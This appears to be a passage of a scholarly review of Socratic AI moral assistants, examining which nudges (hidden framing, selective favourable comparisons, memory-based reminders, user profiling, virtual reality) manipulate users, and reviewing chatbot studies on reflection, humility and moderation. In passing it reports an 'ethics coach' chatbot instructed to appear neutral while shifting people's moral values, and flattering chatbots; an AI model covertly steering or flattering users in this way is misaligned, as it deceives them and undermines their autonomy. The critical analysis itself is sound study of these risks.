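Volkman and Gabriels think the search for a neutral assistant is a mistake. Socrates, they write, "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and people learned from him by arguing with someone who had views of his own. The two propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. Virtual versions of Epictetus, Confucius and Socrates would argue with the user and with each other. The record of their discussions would become a kind of book that the user helped to write and had the final say over.

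In the expenses case, Epictetus might tell her that she cannot control her colleague's honesty. Confucius might ask what she owes him as a colleague, while a mentor trained on Rawls might bring up fairness to the rest of the staff. She would know roughly what each mentor valued and could allow for it, as a newspaper reader does with a columnist. The mentors' values are therefore more transparent than those of a supposedly neutral assistant.

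The mentors seem technically possible. Volkman and Gabriels mention that researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and that experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own writing. Designers could also add the mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels compare the danger of manipulation to that of reading, which people generally consider safe if they read many different books.

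Volkman and Gabriels accept that the system as a whole would come close to the neutrality of a good librarian, but a librarian still has to choose the books. The problem they find in SocrAI therefore partly returns in the choice of mentors. A user can argue with a mentor she finds biased, but she may never notice that a tradition is missing. She might also keep going back to whichever mentor agrees with her, though the mentors' arguments with each other would make this harder if she read them.

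Berber raises the opposite problem, that so many conflicting views could leave a user unable to decide, or convince her that no moral view is better than another. Volkman and Gabriels expect the mentors to make moral life harder, and regard this as the proper job of philosophy. They would judge a user's progress as they judge a philosophy student's, by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of her contributions to the discussion. These criteria seem fair for marking an essay, but they don't test how she behaves, since a student can write perceptively about honesty and still pad her expense claims.

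### Whether a machine can know what to ask

Richter has a more basic objection to both neutral assistants and partisan mentors. He argues that their designers have no adequate account of moral competence, so they cannot say what a user should be learning or tell whether the machine is morally competent. Earlier programs either applied fixed rules or reinforced behaviour found in their data, and neither method could justify the rules or the behaviour. Richter thinks chatbots have the same problem.

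Richter sketches what an account of moral competence would have to cover. A morally competent person can interpret a concept such as harm and recognise the assumptions behind a definition of it. She can also judge which principle suits a case, compare cases and see which similarities matter. Richter imagines a proposal to stop paying for expensive treatment of elderly people to relieve the health budget. It may look sensible to a utilitarian at first. It takes moral imagination to object that everyone deserves equal respect whatever their age, or to ask whether we would accept the rule if we might be the ones left without treatment.

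This is a problem for Lara's claim that SocrAI would be easier to design than a machine that makes moral decisions. He reasons that moral principles often conflict, while the demands for clear concepts, sound logic and accurate facts rarely do. That may be true, but the assistant must still choose which clear, logical and accurate questions to ask. It needs some of the competence that Richter describes to see that an accused man's side of the story matters more than the colour of his tie.

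Volkman and Gabriels would reply that a book can educate its readers without being a moral agent. That is true, but an assistant chooses which question its user considers next, while a reader makes that choice herself. Richter concludes that artificial moral experts as currently built "cannot enhance us morally" without a more radical analysis of the concepts involved. This is probably too strong, because parents and teachers have improved people's moral judgement for centuries without an agreed theory of moral competence, and a machine might do so too. Researchers can test whether a particular assistant helps.

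Richter does share one of Lara's hopes. He thinks people need resistance to develop critical judgement, which is why good friends and teachers do not approve of everything we say. Technology usually removes resistance, and a flattering chatbot removes much of it. An assistant that keeps asking users for their reasons would at least restore some.

### Whether better reasoning makes people act better

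Suppose the user decides to take her colleague to lunch and then avoids him all week. Her reasoning has improved, but Landes and colleagues would not call this moral enhancement, because her motivation is no better.

Lara answers that a convincing argument can move people indirectly, by arousing desires and emotions. He assumes that it will do so more strongly if the user has worked it out herself in a demanding conversation and therefore sees the conclusion as her own. Virtual reality would help by making other people's situations more vivid. After sitting through the meeting about the receipts as the accused man, she might find it harder to treat him as an abstract case of fraud.

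People plausibly care more about conclusions they have worked for, but Lara offers this as an assumption, not a finding. Research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives some reason for doubt. As Volkman and Gabriels describe it, he told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent and using contraception. Most people condemned it at once and then looked for reasons. Many kept their verdict even after repeatedly failing to justify it. Some changed their minds when they had more time and a good argument, so reasoning has some effect. But if people mostly look for reasons to support what they already feel, a user trained by SocrAI might just become better at finding them.

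Weakness of will is a separate problem. Landes and colleagues describe someone who knows she should give her spare money to help others but keeps spending it on frivolous things. Her conclusion is already sound, so it is hard to see what further questioning would achieve. They still prefer Socratic assistants because they think people who see the reasons for themselves can develop better motives. This may be true of someone who has never understood why she should give, but it is less convincing for someone who has understood it for years.

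Lara and Deckers also expect people to be moved by a machine's arguments because they trust it more than a human adviser. If users talk to a machine more reliable than themselves, they write, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". But if an argument persuades people partly because a computer presented it, it relies partly on the computer's authority. Krügel and colleagues' participants followed moral advice about as often without an argument as with one. A Socratic assistant gives no such advice, but its user could take a pointed question as a hint about the right answer and act on it, which would make her more motivated but less autonomous.

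Help with carrying out a decision may do more for someone with a weak will than any of the arguments. The user who has been avoiding her colleague already knows what she thinks, but she could use help choosing a day for the lunch, and perhaps a reminder that morning.

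## Socratic nudges: which ones pass the test of manipulation

The reminder on the morning of the lunch would be a nudge. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy* (2024), Lara and the philosopher Blanca Rodríguez-López ask which nudges SocrAI could use without manipulating anyone. They consider about a dozen and reject only two.

Lara and Rodríguez-López start from the three conditions of manipulation. They think SocrAI's nudges cannot meet the condition about alien criteria, because SocrAI favours no moral conclusion, so they check these nudges only for weak transparency and easy resistibility.

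### The nudges and the verdicts

Some of the nudges would help users judge better. Lara and Rodríguez-López think people rely too much on familiar ideas (anchoring), hold those ideas even more firmly when they see good evidence against them (the backfire effect), and give too much weight to what the majority thinks.

Suppose the user is certain that her colleague never left the office on the day of the taxi rides. The assistant could mention that the building's entry log shows him leaving at noon, and add that the company's auditors rely on that log. It could warn her that she may be judging him by the last person she caught cheating, or keep raising objections to her argument. It could remind her that she once excused a colleague who claimed a private lunch. If she had slept badly, it could show a red traffic light on the screen. It could word its questions so that she became less sure of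 herself without noticing why.

Other nudges would help her act on her decision. The assistant could remind her that she promised on Monday to talk to her colleague by Friday. It could stress that she reached the decision herself, praise her for checking facts more carefully than she did a month ago, or tell her that she now checks them more carefully than most users. Virtual reality could make her feel her colleague's distress at the accusation, or show her how the situation looks from his position.

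Lara and Rodríguez-López judge these nudges as follows:

| Nudge | Type | Weakly transparent? | Easily resistible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing that a source is credible | 3, or 2 if it relies on automatic trust | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Bias warnings and rebuttals | 3 | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Reminders of past inconsistency | 2 | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Traffic light for poor conditions | 3 | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
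| Hidden framings that induce doubt | 1 | No, or only too late | No | Manipulative |
| Reminders of commitments | 3, but resembles 1 | Yes | Depends on the user | Acceptable if adapted to the user |
| Stressing that the decision is the user's own | 3, but resembles 1 | Yes | Depends on the user | Acceptable if adapted to the user |
| Praise for progress | 3, but resembles 1 | Yes | Depends on the user | Acceptable if adapted to the user |
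| Favourable comparison with others | 3, but resembles 1 | Yes | Depends on the user | Acceptable if adapted to the user |
| Virtual reality for emotional empathy | 1 | Not discussed | No | Manipulative |
| Virtual reality for cognitive empathy | Not stated | Not discussed | More so | Acceptable |

They treat most of the nudges as type 3 because the assistant only supplies information. They consider the objection that anyone who supplies some facts leaves out others, and so directs the user's thinking. They answer that nobody can reflect on everything, and that a user gains autonomy if the assistant helps her concentrate on what matters to her "real interests". That answer is reasonable when the assistant saves her from reading the company's entire travel policy, but less reassuring when it has to decide whether she should think about the accused man or the honest staff.

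The verdicts on resistibility are also less secure for nudges that concern judgement, because Lara and Rodríguez-López infer them from transparency rather than examining resistibility separately. They cite Hansen and Jespersen, who argue that transparent type 2 nudges leave people free to choose otherwise in practice as well as in principle. One example is asking patients to repeat the time of an appointment aloud so they feel committed to it. On this view, such nudges empower people because they prompt choices that fit a person's considered preferences.

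But Lara and Rodríguez-López treat the two kinds of reminder in the table differently for no clear reason. When the assistant reminds a user of a commitment she has not kept, they say that some people may find the wish to be consistent hard to resist. They don't raise this concern when they approve of reminding her that she is contradicting something she said last week, though that reminder relies on the same wish. Someone who hates to look inconsistent will probably feel pressure in both cases.

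### Why hidden framing fails

An assistant could prompt a user to reconsider her evidence by asking "What have you checked?" or "How much of this have you *really* checked?" Both questions are about the evidence, but the second suggests that she has checked too little.

Lara and Rodríguez-López reject such framing, even though SocrAI would use it for a good purpose, to teach people to doubt and to reason carefully. They call it a form of deception because users would need close attention and some knowledge of how framing works to notice it. A user who did notice would usually do so after the conversation had moved on from an answer she might not otherwise have given. She would also have missed her chance to object that the wording was not as neutral as the assistant's purpose required.

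They compare her to a driver, like those in Philadelphia, who brakes before he sees that the road markings are an illusion.

This comparison shows some confusion about the types. Earlier in the same paper, Lara and Rodríguez-López classify altered side lines on a road as a type 2 nudge, because the driver may reflect after braking. They also say that all type 2 nudges are weakly transparent and can promote autonomy. Yet their later model of manipulation is a set of road markings that works in much the same way. Hansen and Jespersen classify narrowed side lines as type 1 and framing as type 2, whereas Lara and Rodríguez-López first classify the lines as type 2 and later classify framing as type 1.

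The verdict on framing can still hold, because it depends on whether the user can notice the influence in time, not on the type of nudge. Hansen and Jespersen also regard hidden framing as manipulation. They think it especially objectionable because the person deliberates and then bears full responsibility for a choice someone else manipulated.

The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, however. Unlike a driver who has already braked, a user who later realises that a question was loaded can reconsider it, provided she has not yet reported anyone. Users also learn only afterwards that an assistant has left their mistakes uncorrected for a while, so the argument would count against that practice too, which Lara accepted in 2021. A better objection to hidden framing is that most users would never learn of it.

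*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) suggests a different test, under which an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective choice. Hidden framing is hard to classify on this test because it gets the user to reflect but makes her doubt herself without giving her a reason. If the assistant said openly that she seemed very sure for someone who had seen only two receipts, it would give her a reason she could dispute.

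The assistant may not need to hide its nudges. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the experiments, found fairly consistent evidence that nudges do not become less effective when people have a good opportunity to detect and understand them, though problems with the studies' concepts and methods limit this conclusion. Lara and Rodríguez-López, by contrast, agree with Bovens that nudges work best when hidden, and think type 1 nudges would stop working if they were fully transparent. If the review is right, the assistant could announce that it was going to challenge a user's confidence and still have the same effect. But if people respond to a nudge just as much once they understand it, understanding it may not help them resist, so we can't infer that a nudge is resistible from the fact that it is transparent.

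Consent in advance could partly answer the complaint about timing. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, discusses "second order consent", in which people waive their right not to be deceived after learning what kind of deception to expect. A user might agree, when setting up the assistant, that it could sometimes ask her loaded questions. She would then have a chance to object, though she still could not tell which questions were loaded. Hansen and Jespersen would want her explicit consent to each use, which would reveal the framing.

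### An assistant that remembers everything

Yeung is mainly concerned with nudges that companies personalise and continually update. Digital nudges can be much simpler, such as a default tip in a payment app. Some designs, known as dark patterns, deliberately confuse or rush people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a shopping website might show a countdown timer or falsely claim that only one item is left.

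Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that changes in response to the person it influences. She contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which never changes and slows down an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, works out another from the driver's new position and the traffic. Such systems adjust what a person sees based on their own behaviour and on patterns across the whole population. They also send data back to the company, which can use it for other purposes.

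Yeung worries that companies will use this power for their own ends, and that complex and secret algorithms will hide how they do it. She doubts that asking for consent solves the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts online would take 244 hours a year. Agreeing to share data also doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether other people's emotions affected what they posted, and claimed that the users had consented by accepting its terms of service.

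Lara and Rodríguez-López reply that users need to understand what a nudge means, not how the algorithm works. Suppose a health app shows a sad face when someone has eaten too many carbohydrates. She understands what the sad face is meant to get her to do, and how it is meant to influence her, even if she can't explain the software. Demanding more would be like claiming that cafeteria customers can't understand why the fruit is at the front unless they have studied psychology.

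This reply works for the sad face, because the user knows the target and the app shows the same face whenever she misses it. But after three years of conversations, a moral assistant that remembered everything she had said could find an earlier remark that conflicted with almost any position she took.

In the expenses case, the assistant might remind her that she once said people deserve a chance to explain themselves. She would easily understand the reminder but, unlike a cafeteria customer who can see the other food, she would not see the forty other relevant remarks. She also would not know that the assistant chose this one because she had given in before when it quoted things she said after her own disciplinary hearing. Her ignorance differs from the customer's ignorance of psychology because it concerns why she received this reminder and not another. The selection is part of the method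 of influence, so weak transparency ought to cover it.

Memory also makes it harder to judge resistibility one nudge at a time. An assistant could follow a failed reminder with another, just as Google Maps offers a new route when a driver ignores the first. If a user has a 90% chance of resisting each reminder, and each attempt is independent, she has about a 35% chance of resisting ten in a row. Each nudge might count as easily resistible even though she would probably give in to at least one.

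Designers could address both problems. The assistant could show the user all her relevant remarks, including those that support her present view, and explain how it chose the one it quoted. It could also drop the subject once she declined a reminder. A long memory might then help her to question the assistant, since she could check whether its past reminders usually pushed her in the same direction. These additions would make the reply to Yeung much more convincing, because without them a user could understand every reminder and still not know how the assistant was influencing her.

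### Neutrality by stipulation

Lara and Rodríguez-López say that SocrAI's aims guarantee that it will not influence users by alien criteria. That is true only if the finished assistant does what its designers intend. They approve all its nudges on this point together, so their test would not catch a particular nudge that favoured one moral view.

By stressing the credibility of sources, the assistant could encourage the deference that its questions should prevent. There is little wrong with telling the user that auditors trust the entry log, because the log is evidence about where her colleague was. But suppose someone is thinking about assisted dying, and the assistant mentions a philosopher's argument along with her distinguished career. The career is no reason to accept the argument. Landes and colleagues observe that if we believe something on an expert's authority and then discover that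 her degree was fake, we have reason to doubt what we learned from her. We would have no such reason to doubt a moral argument we had understood for ourselves.

The commitment to doubt is not neutral either. A widow may have promised her husband never to sell the family farm, and may believe that keeping faith with him means not reconsidering whenever the promise becomes inconvenient. An assistant that keeps nudging her to doubt the promise brings in a value she does not share.

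Lara and Rodríguez-López could answer that nobody has to use a Socratic assistant, and that anyone who does has accepted its criteria for examining moral judgements. This seems right if the user knew what those criteria were. But then her consent makes the criteria hers, whether or not they are neutral. The same defence would apply to Klincewicz's Stoic robot if its owner wanted to become a Stoic. Lara approved of that robot in 2021, but he and Rodríguez-López now object that it is not neutral and may not improve anyone's moral decisions.

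### Praise, comparison and a feeling of ownership

The nudges for motivation address a weakness in SocrAI, which is that constant questioning can discourage people. Lara and Rodríguez-López suggest that praise would help users who have lost confidence in their ability to improve. If the assistant's records show that a user now checks her facts more often, telling her so gives her accurate feedback, as a teacher would.

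Comparisons with other users are more doubtful, because the assistant would pass them on only when they were favourable. Suppose it tracks ten skills and a user is above average at two. If it tells her only about those two, everything it says is true, but she may well conclude that she reasons better than most people. The nudge is transparent in the sense that she can tell the comparisons are meant to encourage her, but she can't tell that the assistant has left out the unfavourable ones.

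Lara and Rodríguez-López cite the tax letter as a successful use of comparison, but the letter gave people who were probably behind the majority a reason to catch up. The assistant would instead tell people when they were ahead. Feeling superior may keep them interested in the training, but it is an odd thing to encourage in a programme of moral improvement, and encouraging it comes close to the flattery that made people less willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The assistant could avoid the problem by comparing a user only with her own past, including weeks when she did worse, or by letting her choose to see either all the comparisons or none.

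Lara and Rodríguez-López also want users to value the effort they have put into deliberating and to see the resulting decision as their own, because people are more motivated to act on their own decisions. If a user worked out for herself that she should talk to her colleague, the assistant can truthfully tell her that the decision is hers. But if a series of well-chosen reminders led her to it, telling her this hides the reminders' influence.

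This nudge also undermines one test of whether the others were manipulative. Researchers could ask users whether a decision felt like their own, but their answers would be poor evidence if the assistant had encouraged that feeling.

### Testing resistibility by profiling the user

Lara and Rodríguez-López admit that people differ in how strongly they want to be consistent, to improve or to outdo others. They conclude that using motivational nudges ethically would require studying the user's psychology first and adjusting the nudges to suit her.

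To find out whether a user could resist reminders of her promises, the assistant would probably have to observe how she reacted to them. This would produce a profile of the influences she could not resist, which is the kind of personal information that makes hypernudges powerful. A conscientious designer would use the profile to switch those influences off, but a company that wanted her to renew her subscription could use it to choose its appeals.

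The test also limits what the nudges can achieve. Reminders of commitments are likely to work best on people who hate to break their word, but some of these people will find them hardest to resist, which makes the nudge less safe for them than for users it affects less.

Designers could collect less information by asking the user which nudges she wants and letting her turn each one off. This is less accurate, since people do not always know what influences them. But she would make the decision, and she would not have to hand over a psychological profile to find out whether the assistant was manipulating her.

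### Virtual reality and two kinds of empathy

Lara and Rodríguez-López distinguish a manipulative use of virtual reality from an acceptable nudge. It would be manipulative to make the user feel her colleague's distress, because the scene would act on her emotions so directly and strongly that she would have little chance to resist. They would accept a scene that put her in his position while she remained aware of being herself, because she would learn something about his perspective and be free to think about it.

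It is uncertain whether designers can produce the acceptable kind. Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021) reached the conclusion in the title of their meta-analysis, *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*. They suggest that moving scenes can arouse emotional empathy automatically, whereas understanding another person may take more effort, such as imagining their experiences for oneself. This supports classifying emotional scenes as type 1. Unfortunately, it also suggests that, of the two kinds of nudge, only the one Lara's test forbids is effective.

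Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) found almost the reverse. In their meta-analysis, virtual reality improved perspective-taking by about half a standard deviation (0.51). The estimate for empathy was 0.21, but the true effect could have been zero or even negative. The meta-analysis included only nine independent samples, so neither result is conclusive.

Even if virtual reality improves perspective-taking, a scene can inform people and stir their emotions at the same time. A user who sits in the accused man's chair while his manager questions him may learn how little he has been told, and may also feel ashamed and frightened. Martingano and colleagues recommend designing experiences that challenge people to make an effort to empathise. SocrAI could pause the scene and ask what the man might be thinking. This would give the user time to reflect, but any improvement in perspective-taking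 might then come more from the question than from the headset.

### The backfire effect and the hungry judges

Some of the nudges are remedies for failings that psychologists have reported, and two of the findings behind them have not held up well.

The backfire effect became famous through five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with students in 2005 and 2006. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some articles included a correction. In two experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among students already inclined to hold it. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) says that journalists and other researchers exaggerated this result, and that later studies suggest such effects are "extremely rare in practice".

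The later evidence is much more extensive. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) describes research by Wood and Porter, who tested 52 corrections on 10,100 people and found no backfire effect for any of them. On average, people's answers became more accurate. *Searching for the backfire effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reports that recent studies failed to find the effect even under conditions that should have favoured it.

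This is mostly good news for SocrAI, because many users will accept a correction without a nudge to make them less defensive. It is a greater problem that corrections often wear off. In Nyhan's example, more Americans believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. An assistant might do more good by returning to a fact some weeks later than by looking for signs of backfire.

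A moral assistant might do harm by looking for irrational resistance to objections. A user who becomes more confident after hearing an objection may have found a good answer to it. If the assistant expects such resistance, it may tell her that she is biased when she has been reasoning well.

Most of this research concerns beliefs about facts, and moral judgements may work differently. Nyhan notes that people who accept a correction often interpret it to suit their existing views. The user might accept that her colleague left the office at noon but decide he must have taken the taxi to see a friend.

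Lara and Rodríguez-López argue that hunger is bad for moral deliberation, citing Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's study of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break for food, the rate returned to about 65%.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, argues that scheduling could explain much of this pattern. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would leave more of the favourable ones until afterwards. In a simulation, 12% of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes of a session, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. The simulation did not include hunger or fatigue, but its approval rate fell in much the same way as the real judges' had.

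This explanation assumes that judges could roughly guess how long the next case would take, which Danziger and colleagues doubted. When Glöckner removed the assumption, the simulated drop shrank to roughly 15%, so scheduling may not explain the whole decline. But the order of the cases may not have been random, since critics reported that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account.

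A much larger study, *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023), found the opposite effect. It analysed roughly half a million cases and 10,000 judges. More intense fasting made Muslim judges more likely to acquit, and their rulings led to fewer appeals and reversals. Ramadan involves religious practice as well as going without food, so the study does not isolate the effect of hunger, but its results make it difficult to assume that hunger leads to harsher or worse judgements.

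The traffic light depends on more than hunger, since Lara and Rodríguez-López also mention lack of sleep, noise, heat and hormonal changes. But a red light means that the user is in no state to decide, and the evidence about hunger does not justify that message. Red may also affect her before she has thought about the message, since Hansen and Jespersen list using red to draw attention to a sign as a type 1 nudge. The assistant could instead mention that she has not eaten since breakfast and ask whether she would rather decide after dinner.

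## Chatbots built to make users reflect

An assistant could pass every test for manipulation and still teach its users nothing. Since 2025, researchers have been testing chatbots that do some of what SocrAI would do.

### What would count as learning

Suppose the user with the dishonest colleague spends a month with such a chatbot and says it has made her more thoughtful. This is weak evidence, because people like to think that something they put effort into did them good. Her reaction to hearing that a friend has copied an essay would be better evidence. If she asks for the friend's side, she has applied the habit to a new case, and if she does so without the chatbot, she no longer depends on it. If she then treats the friend fairly, her conduct has improved too.

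Researchers already run tests like these in other subjects. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who had help from the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a programming course whose students had a lesson on learning with chatbots and were tested about six weeks later in a supervised paper exam without AI. If people can use the chatbot during a test, their results might reflect its help instead of what they have learned. For example, if SocrAI reminds a user of her inconsistencies, she will contradict herself less while it is running, whether or not she has learned anything.

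Ethics exams are harder to set because examiners disagree about the answers. Studies of ethics teaching for nurses often use questionnaires about moral sensitivity instead. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* found mixed results. In one study, students who interviewed people playing patients improved more than students who analysed written cases. In another, five weeks of videos and group work made no significant difference.

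### Rating the chatbot instead of the user

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* is the study closest to SocrAI in its aims, but it did not test any users. Wu, Wang and Liu gave five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, four personas to adopt: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a "rational counsellor" that analysed costs, benefits and principles, and a "virtue exemplar" meant to show practical wisdom.

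Five models each discussed six dilemmas in each of four personas. In one dilemma, an employee has found serious financial fraud at work and is afraid of losing her job if she reports it. For each dilemma, the researchers sent three scripted messages that described the problem, expressed distress or doubt, and finally asked what the model would choose in the user's place. The models gave 360 replies in total.

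Coders rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotions, neutrality about values, constructive challenge, and building a relationship. The results were as follows:

| Persona | Mean rating | Balance score | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Socratic questioner | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
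| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

The Socratic questioner had the highest mean rating, but the virtue exemplar had the highest final score because its ratings varied less across the six qualities. The final score is the mean multiplied by a balance score of 1 − (standard deviation ÷ mean), so it equals the mean minus the standard deviation. The Socratic questioner therefore scored 4.60 (5.95 − 1.35), and the virtue exemplar scored 5.36 (5.64 − 0.28).

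There is no obvious reason to subtract one standard deviation, but a slightly different penalty wouldn't have changed the ranking. The Socratic questioner would have beaten the virtue exemplar only if the penalty had been less than about three tenths as large. The ranking depends more on what the researchers chose to rate. The Socratic questioner was weak at emotional support, which is a fault in a counsellor but close to what Lara wanted when he asked for an assistant that does not imitate emotions. The virtue exemplar also had an advantage because it was instructed to combine the other three personas' strengths.

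The ratings are somewhat fragile, since two people rated about a fifth of the conversations and the lead researcher rated the rest alone. But the main limitation is that the user's side of the conversation was scripted, so the study could not measure how far a chatbot "successfully facilitates the user's autonomous moral development", which is how Wu and colleagues say a moral assistant should be judged. A reply earned full marks for supporting autonomy if it said something like "only you can decide", which a chatbot can easily say just before asking a leading question. The ethics coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which had instructions to seem neutral while shifting people's judgements, might have scored rather well.

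### A rule for choosing the next question

Lara and Deckers say little about how a polite chatbot should decide what to ask. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) offer a rule in *Reflecti-Mate* for choosing questions for people facing a big decision, such as whether to move for a job.

The user first writes down her thoughts without help. The software sorts them into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, circumstances and other people) and experiential ones (what happened in the past). It scores each category by adding the number of thoughts in it to the number of details that support them. The chatbot then either asks about a category the user has neglected or follows up a thought she has barely developed.

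Suppose the user with the dishonest colleague writes three external thoughts about the receipts, with four supporting details, and one internal thought, that she feels cheated. She scores 7 for external thoughts, 1 for internal and 0 for experiential. The chatbot might ask whether she has ever been in a similar situation, which could remind her of her own disciplinary hearing.

This rule partly addresses the worry that an assistant steers people by its choice of questions, because it has the assistant ask each user about whatever she has left out. A moral version could keep a list of the people affected. If a user had considered only the honest staff, it would ask her about the accused man, and if she wanted to protect him, it would ask about the staff. Designers would still have to decide who belonged on the list.

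In an experiment with 128 people, those who used this chatbot combined the language of reasoning, emotion and experience more than those who used a chatbot with the same goals but no such record. They also felt better supported in reflecting on all sides of the decision. But people who are asked about their feelings will write more about them. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not check whether participants thought more broadly when they made their next decision without a chatbot.

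### Twelve minutes of intellectual humility

There is better evidence that chatbots can change what people believe about themselves. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to increase intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. This is close to the doubt that Lara and Rodríguez-López want SocrAI to encourage.

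Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 American adults to one of two 12-minute chats with GPT-4.1. In the treatment group, the chatbot asked one open question at a time. It spent four minutes helping people understand intellectual humility, then had them apply the idea to situations it described, and finally had them come up with situations of their own. People in the control group chatted about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

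Participants rated themselves on six statements before the chat, immediately after it and two weeks later. On the seven-point scale, the treatment group rose by 0.26 points and the control group by 0.07. The difference of 0.19 points is a moderate effect (Hedges' g = 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation). Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.19 points (g = 0.41) among the 346 people who completed all three questionnaires. The effect did not detectably depend on people's politics or personality.

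Averages don't show how many people changed. Mahjabin and Baten calculated that an individual's score had to rise by about 0.78 points before they could rule out measurement error. By that standard, 14.5% of the treatment group improved, compared with 4.5% of the control group, so the chat produced a clear improvement in roughly one person in ten.

The difficulty is that the six statements overlap with what the chatbot was instructed to teach: awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. One statement is "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and another is about reconsidering opinions in the light of new evidence. Participants therefore spent 12 minutes learning that these attitudes are good and then rated themselves on them. Some may have become humbler, but others may have learned how a humble person would answer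 without changing their attitudes.

Mahjabin and Baten reply that behaviour is hard to interpret too. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict. They add that people with high scores on such questionnaires tend to look for more information and judge arguments better. But it doesn't follow from this correlation that raising a person's score will make her do these things.

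Earlier attempts are another reason for caution. Mahjabin and Baten mention a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy summer camp that did not measurably increase students' humility. A 12-minute chat may have done better because its questions were well designed, but a simpler explanation is that it was much closer to the questionnaire. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the questions from that of the teaching, because no group simply read a page about intellectual humility.

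More humility is not always a moral improvement, either. Someone who is certain that she should not humiliate a junior colleague gains little by telling herself she may be wrong.

### Moderate views on guns and abortion

*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. Participants used deliberation.io, a website for public debate, to discuss contested American policies with an AI that asked Socratic questions. The experiments measured people's opinions and some of their behaviour, as well as their view of themselves.

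The first experiment concerned gun regulation and mental illness. It compared Socratic dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph, talking to an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and using an AI that only corrected grammar. The Socratic dialogue made people with extreme positions significantly more moderate than the alternatives did. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate, gave more to causes associated with the other party, and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

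These comparisons are unusually good. The grammar tool rules out the explanation that using any AI was enough, and the reflective paragraph rules out the explanation that thinking quietly about the subject was enough. The donations also show that the effects went beyond slider ratings. But the effects had partly faded after a month, and there was very little change on issues that participants had not discussed.

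It is less clear that anyone's judgement got better. Braley (2025), *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, which appears to be the registration for this project, named two main outcomes in advance. One was the thoughtfulness of people's arguments, which raters would score for clarity, coherence and depth. The other was compromise, defined as moving from an extreme position towards the middle of a scale from −5 to +5. According to *Beyond argumentation*, people became more moderate because they considered more perspectives, not because they argued better.

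This result is partly encouraging for SocrAI, because the dialogue seems to have helped people understand other perspectives, which is one of Lara's aims. But he also wants users to reason better, and moderation is not a sign of better reasoning. A person who moves from −5 to −3 counts as compromising whether she has found a good objection to her view or merely become unsure of herself. In 1850, support for equal voting rights for women was an extreme position, and a conversation that moved a supporter toward the middle would have made her views worse.

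The choice of scale also matters. People at either end of a scale can only move inwards, so a conversation that unsettled their views in no particular direction would still make them more moderate on average. The donations suggest that this does not fully explain the results, but researchers could check by including a few questions on which the well-supported answer lies at one end. If the chatbot moved people towards the middle on those questions too, it would be teaching them to be moderate rather than to judge well.

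The designers do not seem to have told the chatbot to push people towards the centre, since the registration describes one that asks open questions and offers no opinions. But they did choose compromise as a measure of success, and designers tend to keep whatever version of a chatbot scores best. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which helped to develop the website, writes of using AI while "optimizing for inclusivity, engagement, and consensus". In July 2025 it announced that Washington, D.C. would be the first American city to use the site. A city has good reason to want consensus because it has to settle on a policy. Someone trying to work out whether abortion is wrong does not have that reason, and may think compromise is the one answer that cannot be right. Even if the chatbot asked her only open questions, consensus would be a measure of success that she does not share.

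The effects occurred mainly among people who had little confidence in their views, had little contact with the other party and were easily influenced by political leaders. Perhaps they had never properly heard the other side, and the chatbot helped them consider it. But such people may also be especially likely to take a question as a hint about what to think. Participants who used the Socratic AI felt as much in control as those in the other groups, which is reassuring, but people who follow a hint can also feel in control.

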